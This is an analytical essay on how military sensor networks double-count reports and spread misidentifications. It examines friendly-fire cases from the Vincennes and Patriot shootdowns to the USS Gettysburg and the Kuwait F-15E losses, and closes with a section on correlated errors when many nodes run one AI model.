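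The label therefore has to identify the original observation, not the latest sender, by giving the sensor, the time and a unique number. Every receiver keeps a list of the observations it has already counted and ignores repeats. This works if the ships pass on observations one by one, but they often pass on fused estimates because these are shorter and more useful. B's estimate might contain observations 1 and 2, and C's might contain 1 and 3. A ship that receives both can see from the labels that observation 1 is included twice, but to remove one copy it needs to know what observation 1 contributed. Messages therefore have to include each observation's contribution as well as the fused estimate, and they grow with every ship they pass through. A practical network might use labels where they are preserved and covariance intersection elsewhere.

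Labels recording where a report came from get lost when people handle the data. An analyst who reads a track from one system and types it into another, as many still do in American operations centres, creates what looks like a new report. So does an officer who repeats something heard on a voice circuit. Intelligence services may also deliberately remove the origin to protect a source, so two agencies relying on the same informant can appear to confirm each other.

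Even perfect labels trace only messages, not their causes. Observations by two sensors at different times will have different labels, but both may be wrong for the same reason.

### Two Patriot batteries and one Navy jet

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A battery of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified its air defence headquarters, the Information Coordination Center. The centre designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the jet. Its crew also took it for a missile and decided that it was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The centre ordered two missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

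US Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary of its investigation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports had made operators at both batteries and at the centre "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", when the object they were all detecting was a US Navy jet.

The second battery had its own radar and made its own detection, so a system of labels would have accepted the two reports as separate observations. But both crews used the same equipment, which had a known weakness. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviewed two decades of records for the Army Research Laboratory after the shootdowns. It describes a series of operational tests indicating that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify air targets. Developers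 had not fully fixed the problem in software upgrades, and operator training had not covered it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a battery recognises every real missile and mistakes 5 percent of friendly jets for missiles. Its report has a ratio of 20 (100 divided by 5). If a jet's height, speed or angle has already led one battery to make this mistake, the chance that an identical battery nearby makes it too may be more like 50 percent. The ratio of the second report, given the first, is then only 2 (100 divided by 50). Starting again from odds of 1 to 999, the two reports together justify a belief of about 4 percent that the object is a missile, whereas two independent reports would justify about 29 percent.

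In Iraq that spring, the odds of a real missile were much higher than 1 in 1,000. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in three weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7, so they had good reason to be quick. Still, if the figures above are even roughly right, their second report provided perhaps a tenth of the evidence it seemed to.

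The summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has offered a hypothesis in a set of slides titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. When two similar radars in the same mode track one aircraft, pulses from one can bounce off the aircraft and reach the other at an unexpected moment. The receiving radar may then register a "ghost" farther away than the aircraft. Postol calculated that, at certain heights and distances, the ghost would appear to climb and fall like a ballistic missile. If that happened, one battery helped create the false target on the other's screen, in addition to the weakness they shared. Postol relied on calculated trajectories and estimated battery positions. Nobody has publicly confirmed his hypothesis, though the Army's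 own history of the campaign lends it some support by saying that electronic interference could have contributed to the shootdown of the American jet.

Eleven days earlier, another Patriot battery had destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the failure of the Tornado's IFF was one of the contributing factors. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was working alone because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. Patriot crews could evidently make this kind of mistake without being misled by a network, and a working link might have given this crew a chance to learn that the aircraft was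 British. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticised the inability to combine data from Patriot's radar and other battlefield sensors, according to SpaceNews. The lesson of the F/A-18 is therefore about how much weight to give a second report, and batteries should still send them.

### The USS Vincennes and track 4474

A better-documented case from fifteen years earlier shows how one wrong reading can spread by voice, and perhaps also by track number. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Most of what follows comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal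 Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team had the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles.

The first wrong report concerned identity. As the airliner left the runway, the ship's identification supervisor selected it on his screen, which set his IFF equipment to listen for replies from the area of the airfield. The listening area did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. In that time he saw a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground and that the weather had carried it unusually far. A reply from a parked aircraft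 would have appeared whether the plane taking off was a fighter or an airliner, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about Flight 655 was about 1.

He announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit. From then on the reading turned up all over the place:

- An operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.
- The ship's senior air-warfare officer reported an inbound Iranian F-14 to the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, in Bahrain, and asked whether he agreed with the plan to shoot. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time data link and could not check the identification.
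- The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, learned from the Vincennes that the contact was an F-14.

Rogers could now see the label, hear it from his officers and know that his superior had accepted it, but all three came from one code on one indicator. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the track data, queried the aircraft again and got only a civilian reply. This did not change the label, partly because Iranian military aircraft were known to send civilian codes as well. The ship also detected no radar emissions from the contact, which should have counted against the label, but Rogers reasoned that an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

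One officer dissented, jumping up to tell Rogers and the air-warfare officer that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily, and it had reached 13,500 feet when the first missile struck. But in about the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator was calling out a falling altitude, and three others on watch supported him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that "it is not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". The four reports of a descent may therefore all have come from one person's mistake.

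Rogers later offered an explanation for the reported descent that involves track numbers. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes it based on interviews with him. The Vincennes and the Sides shared tracks over Link 11, an older relative of Link 16. Each ship had its own block of numbers, so a track's number also showed which ship had entered it.

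The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides detected it at almost the same moment and entered it as 4131, a number that by Rogers's account did not belong to its block. The Aegis computers correctly recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft and kept 4131. But the system did not alert the operators to the change, and 4474 was now available for reuse. Far away, the destroyer USS Spruance gave that number to a US Navy A-6 attack jet that was descending and speeding up. The British ship HMS Manchester then relayed the track into the southern Gulf network.

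With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the four digits into a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, which was true of the A-6, more than 100 miles from the airliner. Flight 655 was climbing and flying at less than 390 knots.

In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical branch, presents the mix-up as fact. *The Vincennes incident*, which re-examines the data from Fogarty's investigation, calls it only "one possible explanation". It would be a mistake to count these retellings as separate confirmations, since the known source for Rogers's question and the reply is his recollection.

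The ship's recordings support part of the story. One console operator looked up track 4474 for five seconds when the airliner was between about 20 and 25 miles away. The system showed an aircraft 110 miles away on a very different bearing, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. So the number was in use again, for another aircraft, at about the right time. The investigators concluded that there had been no "track crossover", but they meant that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, so their finding doesn't cover the reuse of 4474.

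There are two objections to treating the track number as the main cause. A U.S. Naval Institute case study points out that it cannot have led Rogers to his original intention, because he had announced that he would shoot before the airliner came within 20 miles, and by his own account 4474 reappeared only at about that point. But he then held his fire for another ten miles or so, and reports of a dive could have helped to end his hesitation. The timing of those reports is a bigger problem. Correct altitudes were still reaching Rogers until the airliner was about 15 miles away, and the coordinator remembered reporting the descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles. By then nobody could have got a fresh reading for the A-6 by typing 4474, because the system had dropped that track forty seconds after the five-second look-up.

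The reassigned number may therefore have first suggested a descent, while the coordinator may have been reading out something else at the end. The investigators suggested that he mixed up range and altitude, or that he gave only the range, which was falling, and his listeners took it for altitude. Two Navy medical officers thought that stress and the conviction that this was an F-14 had distorted what he saw. None of these explanations rules out the others. Memory is not a reliable guide here either. The air-control supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

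The officers who reviewed the decision disagreed about how much any of this influenced it. Crowe thought that even without the F-14 label the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the report of a descent probably had not settled the matter. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last such report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's team wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers. Crowe has a point about the label, because the ship was in a gunfight and the contact was closing and did not answer. But Rogers waited at 20 miles, which suggests he was open to evidence, and knowing that the aircraft was climbing steadily through 12,000 feet would have given him a reason to keep waiting.

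### Whom the crews believed

In the Patriot case, investigators and reviewers blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley writes that it leads operators to fail to monitor the system and to habitually do whatever it recommends. Major General Michael Vane, the commander who asked for Hawley's review, had complained of "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot crews. The crews had trained largely through rote drills, and their organisation had taught them to react quickly and not to question the system.

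Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who did what the Army had trained them to do. Over 25 years, designers had automated one function after another and left the crews whatever remained, without working out whether people could do it. The Army had also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key posts, both at the batteries and at the coordination centre. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, destroying missiles in nine and friendly aircraft in two. A crew will find it hard to stay suspicious of a system that is right nine times in 11, especially if nobody has told them what kind of mistake it makes.

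Automation bias can also cause double counting that labels on reports would not show. If the software classifies a track as a missile and an operator confirms it without checking, the report goes up the chain with the operator's judgement attached. The officer who receives it may think that the software and the operator each examined the evidence. But if the operator would have confirmed anything the software produced, the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it adds no evidence that the track is a missile.

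On the Vincennes, by contrast, the computers had the altitude right, but the crew relied on each other's mistaken reports. The senior air-warfare officer could have read the true figure on his own console. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking, because they came from men he had served with and considered reliable. The data, he testified, "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens did not show altitude, so Rogers would have had to look at a smaller display, and he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. More faith in the display might have saved the airliner, whereas the F/A-18's pilot might have lived if the Patriot crews had trusted theirs less. General advice to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have been wrong in one case or the other. In both cases, the crews lacked a check by someone who had not already heard the mistaken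 conclusion.

The Sides could have supplied an independent check. Its captain, David Carlson, had practically the same picture as Rogers over Link 11, and his own radar was tracking the airliner. He saw that the contact was climbing, slow and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. He told his officers that it was not a threat. Cox writes that Carlson took it for a civilian airliner, but in Carlson's own account to the Naval Institute, he still thought it might be a harmless F-14.

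Then Carlson heard Rogers announce that he would shoot. He went through the evidence again and began to doubt himself. The Vincennes had a far more powerful radar system and an intelligence team on board. Carlson thought, "He must know something I don't know," and did not send his assessment.

Deferring to someone with better information is often sensible, but it goes wrong when that person's confidence doesn't come from the information. Carlson couldn't tell whether Rogers's did, because he knew what Rogers had concluded but not why. The label was based on a single military reply that nobody had been able to repeat. If the message had included this, Carlson might have been less impressed.

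Carlson's silence can distort the odds as much as double counting does. Suppose that the report of an F-14 has a ratio of 20, and that Carlson's observations point just as strongly the other way, with a ratio of 1/20. Together they cancel, and the odds return to 1 to 999. If Carlson says nothing, the odds stay at 20 to 999, which is 20 times too high. Counting the F-14 report twice would also inflate the odds by a factor of 20. A crew that hears no objection may also take the silence for agreement, although an officer who defers to them would be silent whether or not he agreed.

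Some of Carlson's operators on board the Sides had read the transponder code and recognised a civilian flight, of a type American crews called a "haj" flight after the Muslim pilgrimage, but Carlson learned this only after the missiles had hit. One operator recalled telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Less than a minute before the launch, the Sides broadcast a warning that included the aircraft's civilian code. Carlson later accepted some responsibility, saying that if he had pressed for another look and his men had come forward, he might have gone back to Rogers and told him that the contact looked like an airliner.

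## When more connections help and when they spread the error

The crew of the USS Sides received a wrong identification over their data link to the Vincennes, while their own radar showed the airliner correctly. People who favour denser networks argue that with more sensors on an object, someone is likelier to notice a mistake, while people who fear such networks worry that the links carry one crew's mistake to everyone else. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends mostly on whether the linked units have evidence of their own.

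### What extra sensors are worth

Suppose that three sensors each misidentify 1 percent of contacts, and that the network accepts whatever at least two of them report. If their errors are independent, the majority errs when exactly two sensors are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, roughly a thirtieth as often as one sensor alone, which is a strong argument for more sensors.

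Now let a tenth of each sensor's errors come from something that affects all three at once, such as spoofed satellite signals or a fault in software they all run. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It spoils 0.1 percent of identifications, and no vote can rescue those, because all three sensors agree on the wrong answer. The other 0.9 percent of errors are still independent:

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

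The vote now errs about 0.12 percent of the time. That is four times as often as before, though still only an eighth as often as a single sensor. Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps:

| Sensors (majority decides) | Errors if all are independent | Errors if a tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10% |

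The last column never falls below 0.1 percent, however many sensors the network has. To lower that figure, the network's designers must remove the shared cause or add a sensor that it doesn't affect. For example, a sailor with binoculars makes many mistakes, but satellite spoofing doesn't cause them.

The table also assumes that everyone waits for a majority. But forces often alert everybody as soon as one sensor reports a missile, because missing a real missile would do more harm than a false alarm. Under that rule, each new sensor adds false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless contacts, a network of three will raise one on about 3 percent, and a network of fifty on about 40 percent. Adding sensors can therefore reduce or increase false alarms, depending on how the network combines their reports.

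### When an error spreads and when it dies out

A simple calculation shows how far an error will travel. Each unit that believes a false report sends it to 8 others, say, and each of those has a 10 percent chance of passing it on uncorrected. Every sender then produces 0.8 new senders on average, so each round is smaller than the last and the error dies out. At 20 percent, every sender produces 1.6 new ones. Ten rounds later there would be about 110 new senders for each original one, if the network were large enough. The rule is the one epidemiologists use for infections:

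new senders per sender = recipients × chance that each passes the error on uncorrected

An error can spread through the whole network only if, on average, more than one recipient per sender passes it on. Even when that average is 0.8, an error has an average of five senders, counting the first, before it disappears. Together they reach up to 40 recipients, one of whom might control a missile battery. At 1.6, about 30 percent of errors still die out by chance, mostly in the first few rounds.

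If planners double the recipients from 8 to 16 and nothing else changes, the average number who pass the error on rises from 0.8 to 1.6. With 50 recipients, more than 98 percent would have to stop the error for it to die out. The fear of dense networks rests on this arithmetic, which leaves out the chance that recipients will object to the error. Suppose each unit has a 20 percent chance of passing the error on if nobody objects, and each unit linked to it has an independent 5 percent chance of spotting the mistake and saying so. One objection is enough to stop the unit from passing the error on.

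| Links per unit | New senders per sender, if no one can object | New senders per sender, if each linked unit may object |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 1.03 |
| 60 | 12.0 | 0.55 |

Up to about 20 links, additional ones mostly spread the error. Beyond that, they add objections faster than copies of the error, and at 60 the error dies out again. The right-hand column applies only if linked units observe the object themselves. If they see only the shared display, they have no grounds to object, and the middle column applies. The 5 percent figure is invented. The assumption that one objection is enough is generous, since an officer on the Vincennes objected and the captain raised his hand and carried on.

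The sociologist Duncan Watts found a similar turning point in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002). Each member of his network adopts a new state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have adopted it. If the fraction is 18 percent, one neighbour is enough to convert a member that has five, but a member with six neighbours needs two. Large cascades are then possible only if members average between about one and six neighbours. A sparser network is split into pieces too small for a large cascade, while in a denser one most members have too many unconverted neighbours to adopt the new state. Near the upper limit, Watts found that nearly all disturbances stay small but a very rare one takes over almost the entire network, so a long record of small, contained errors does not rule out a large one.

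The model adds the useful idea that many connections can make a unit harder to persuade, but it leaves out most of what a crew would do about a doubtful contact. Its members can observe only each other, not the world, and they never change back once converted, so nobody corrects an error. The links are also random, whereas military networks have headquarters, where an officer who relabels a track can change it on every linked screen in one step.

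In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modeled a different danger, in which two networks depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications system that controls it. A failure in the first disables part of the second, which disables more of the first, and so on. A single random network with an average of four links per node can lose about 75 percent of its nodes at random before it breaks up. If two such networks depend on each other node for node, a loss of about 39 percent is enough, and the collapse is abrupt. Later work by members of the same group found that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network.

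Forces that operate in several domains have dependencies of this kind. For example, their radios may take their timing from satellites. But failed nodes in Buldyrev's model stop working, whereas a false signal leaves every node running normally while users believe the wrong thing, which is harder to notice and may do more harm. The basic model also leaves out backups, such as the compass a ship still has when it loses satellite navigation.

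### When nobody has time to correct it

None of these calculations accounts for time. An error that takes a week to reach 40 people is only embarrassing, because someone will have looked into it by then. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and one of the book's two main ideas is about time. He called a system tightly coupled if it has no slack, so that one part's failure reaches others too fast for anyone to step in. His other idea was interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see.

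Perrow classed nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled, unlike universities, which are complex but usually have time to correct mistakes, or dams, which are tightly coupled but fail in ways people understand. He argued that systems with both properties will sooner or later have serious accidents whatever their operators do. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help much, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a problem with command, because complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and rehearsed responses, and an organisation can't fully have both.

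A Patriot crew with 90 seconds to deal with a missile works in a tightly coupled system. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala applied Perrow's argument to nuclear warning in 1999, pointing to the "tight coupling of sensors, assessment centers, and response systems".

Perrow's critics Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other organisations that were complex and tightly coupled yet had very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight decks where crews trained constantly, watched each other's work, and let authority pass to whoever knew most about the problem. Any sailor on deck who saw a danger, even the most junior, had a duty to suspend flight operations. On this view, people can provide slack in a system even when its machinery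 has none.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces. He had expected the records to support the optimists, but he found so many near-accidents that he mostly sided with Perrow. Accidents alone can't easily settle the dispute, because the optimists can blame any accident on a lapse in good practice, and Perrow's side can reply that good practice always lapses eventually.

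### Hubs, shared networks and nuclear danger

The shape of a network matters as well as its density. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a network's shape determines which kind of nuclear danger a cyberattack creates. She distinguishes three kinds of nuclear use. Deliberate use is part of a state's strategy. Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war in a way that nobody intended, for example because one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Accidental use happens without anyone choosing it, as when an order is misunderstood or a safety mechanism fails.

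Her four cases differ in whether a few large hubs or many small nodes carry the traffic, and in whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

| | A few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks shared | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

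If a country's nuclear network runs through a few hubs used for nothing else, an enemy who gets into one can be fairly confident of crippling the network, and may be tempted to strike first. If the same hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle and find that it has also badly damaged a nuclear power's ability to see an attack coming. If the network is spread across many small nodes, no single node is worth much as a target, but the network becomes so complicated that its own users can't predict how it will fail.

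Schneider worries less about false signals from individual sensors than about attacks on the centres that process their data. Early warning once depended on a few satellites, but now many different sensors contribute, and software can compare their reports and discard one that disagrees with the rest. In theory, this makes it very hard for an attacker to change the common operating picture by falsifying one sensor. But the reports are compared in a small number of processing centres, and someone who altered the data or the algorithms there could mislead everybody at once. She considers this the most dangerous kind of attack. It could also do damage after it was discovered, because operators might stop believing anything the system showed them.

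This fits the arithmetic of the vote, because discarding the odd one out works only if the others are right. Schneider names satellite navigation and shared components as weaknesses that many weapons have in common. The four cases, however, are hypotheses that she does not test against events. She also expects manipulated data to lead mainly to accidental use, but a leader who launched because of a false picture would have decided to launch, which is not an accident by her own definition. Her claim that centralised networks break easily holds for attacks aimed at the hubs, but random faults threaten such networks less. *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed that networks with a few large hubs survive random losses rather well, because most of the nodes they lose are small.

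### How the Gettysburg's checks failed together

When the USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s in December 2024, its crew had at least five ways to tell that the jets were friendly: Link 16, IFF, the ship's own radar, the radar of an early-warning aircraft overhead, and knowledge of when the jets were due back. All five failed that night. The Navy's investigation report, published a year later with many passages blacked out, gives enough detail to trace each failure.

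The first problem was the schedule. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship did not help plan that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return. Air Force Times reported that the air defence briefing did not reach all the units involved. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was the target of the strikes, then retaliated with drones and missiles sooner than anyone expected. Commanders kept more jets in the air to deal with them, and the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

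Link 16 had come back by then, though it was still unreliable. As the jets headed home, a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main air-search radar until shortly before the missiles were launched. The early-warning aircraft was also having trouble with its radar, and the watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information centre.

The ship's remaining means of identifying aircraft was its identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of the system's intermittent faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the encrypted military mode failed to appear, and replies did not match tracks from another of the ship's networks. The sailors on watch did not know that the system wasn't working.

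A broken check that everyone trusts is worse than no check. Suppose that with a working IFF system a friendly jet fails to answer 2 percent of the time, while a missile never answers. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the system has failed, silence is equally likely from both, so it is no evidence either way. A crew will ignore the silence if they know about the fault, but otherwise they will count it as strong evidence of an attack. The Gettysburg's crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so they had no reason to think the contact was a friendly jet.

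Before the cruiser fired on two friendly jets, watchstanders elsewhere in the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The investigators also found that the admiral in command of the group should have prevented the second shot, though he had little time to do so because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The group's battle watch captain then let almost five minutes pass without ordering a cease-fire, while calls to stop went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had also been tracking a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

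Accounts of the second missile differ. AP reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew told investigators that they saw the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as it passed.

The Navy mostly blamed Hodges, whose decision the investigators called "neither reasonable nor prudent", and removed him from command in January 2025. The investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, which seems inconsistent with the malfunctions it then describes.

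If five checks each fail independently one time in ten, all five will fail together once in 100,000 times. The Houthis had tried to attack American ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 warships took part in the fighting, so there were many chances for a coincidence. Still, shared causes probably explain more than bad luck does. According to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or to cruisers but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. Another shared cause was the lack of joint training, which left the crew unaware of the flight schedule and made people across the group less ready to challenge each other when the labels looked wrong.

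Both sides in the argument about Perrow could cite this case as support. The landing helicopter that narrowed the radar's view just as the jets were returning is the kind of interaction he thought nobody could plan for. But the Berkeley researchers had found their best examples of reliability on aircraft carriers, and the qualities the investigators found missing (training together, cohesion, people who speak up) are close to those the researchers had admired. The finding that there was enough time slightly favours the Berkeley view, because there would not have been enough in a truly tightly coupled system.

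### Three American jets over Kuwait

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait a little after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM announced an investigation into the cause.

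Neither government appears to have published the result. According to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, the latest official figures, compiled by the Congressional Research Service and reported in September, list the three jets as lost to friendly fire. That classification does not establish how it happened.

Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, although "air defences" might suggest missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal's sources, also unnamed, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. A video discussed in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) seems to show the attacker close enough to have recognised an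 F-15E by eye, if it is genuine.

A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found the episode "perplexing". He said a pilot on an air defence mission first queries the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, flies closer to look. Even an unidentified aircraft isn't a target unless it behaves in a hostile way, he said. It is not clear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Kuwaiti forces were under strain, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

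In June, Iranian state television interviewed three masked men who said they had flown two old F-5 fighters to Kuwait at less than 50 feet, in radio silence, and bombed Camp Buehring, an American base. They claimed that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. In *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, Binnie (2026) reports this only as a claim and notes that the Wall Street Journal's account is also uncorroborated. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft makes some sort of raid plausible but doesn't support the rest of the story, and the men would have every reason to take credit for three American jets. They also placed their raid on the second day of the war, but the F-15Es fell on the morning of the third, local time.

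CENTCOM has since attributed the loss of a fourth American fighter in the war to friendly fire. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, adds that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The finding is preliminary and does not identify the cause of the targeting error.

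### Too much networking, or too little?

The Gettysburg shootdown seems at first to be a case of too little connection. If Link 16 and IFF had been working properly, the cruiser's crew would probably have seen friendly symbols instead of unknown contacts. A lawyer on the strike group's staff did see friendly symbols, but a minute too late. The shootdown is therefore not evidence that ships should have fewer links.

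But a crew with no data link might also have done better, because they would have known they were missing information and had reason to radio the carrier to ask whether its jets were all back. The Gettysburg's crew assumed that their intermittent network was always working. More links would not have corrected that assumption, though a clear warning that IFF was down might have.

The Kuwait incident isn't yet evidence for either view. The sensor network may have had little to do with it if the Kuwaiti pilot attacked within sight of the jets. But if a controller had told him over a link that the aircraft ahead were Iranian, then the link passed on a false report and he acted on it. The two explanations call for opposite remedies, and only the investigators can determine which is correct.

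There is no evidence of a cascade in either case. One cruiser did all the shooting over the Red Sea, and if the Wall Street Journal is right, one jet did all the shooting over Kuwait. The number of victims grew because one shooter repeated a mistake, and no other unit is reported to have copied it. The two shootdowns show how a false identification gets past the people who should catch it, but they are poor evidence that such errors spread through whole networks.

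The friendly-fire losses are also a biased sample, because when a link corrects a wrong label, the jet lands safely and nobody writes a report about it. According to CENTCOM's commander, about 200 fighters had taken part in the campaign against Iran by 3 March and flown about 2,000 strikes, in skies full of drones and missiles. Some of those aircraft presumably got home because a network identified them correctly. Without knowing how often that happened, we cannot tell from the losses whether networking makes friendly fire more or less common.

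### One AI model at many nodes

If every ship, battery and headquarters uses the same AI model to identify objects, they all share its flaws. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, warns that such a failure would be "replicated across every node running the same AI model". It gives the example of a Soviet-designed tank used by an allied army. A model that has learned to associate such tanks with the enemy will label the allied tank hostile with high confidence, and will repeat the error at every post that uses the model to identify one.

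The article is an opinion piece, and its main scenario is invented but instructive. A model marks an allied convoy as hostile with 92 percent confidence, operators accept this, and the strike goes ahead until a separate intelligence cell recognises the vehicles. The cell is able to save the convoy because it works from delayed voice messages rather than the model.

Ruzic contrasts this with 2003, when he says the fault lay in a single Patriot battery. That is true of the British Tornado, but two batteries made the same mistake about the American F/A-18 because they ran the same engagement logic. The Gettysburg's IFF fault also existed across the fleet, with no AI involved. Forces have long bought identical equipment that shares the same faults. An AI model would extend the problem to judgements that people used to make separately, each with their own habits and blind spots.

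In the earlier vote, three sensors that each err 1 percent of the time, with a tenth of the errors shared, produce a wrong majority about 0.12 percent of the time. If all three feed their images to copies of one model and the shared portion rises to 70 percent, the rate rises to about 0.70 percent, and the second and third sensors become nearly useless as checks. A better model could make up for this, but it would need to err five to six times less often than the mixed systems it replaced. That may well be achievable, given how fast models are improving. The 70 percent is a guess, and it would be lower if the sensors saw the object from different angles or in different wavelengths.

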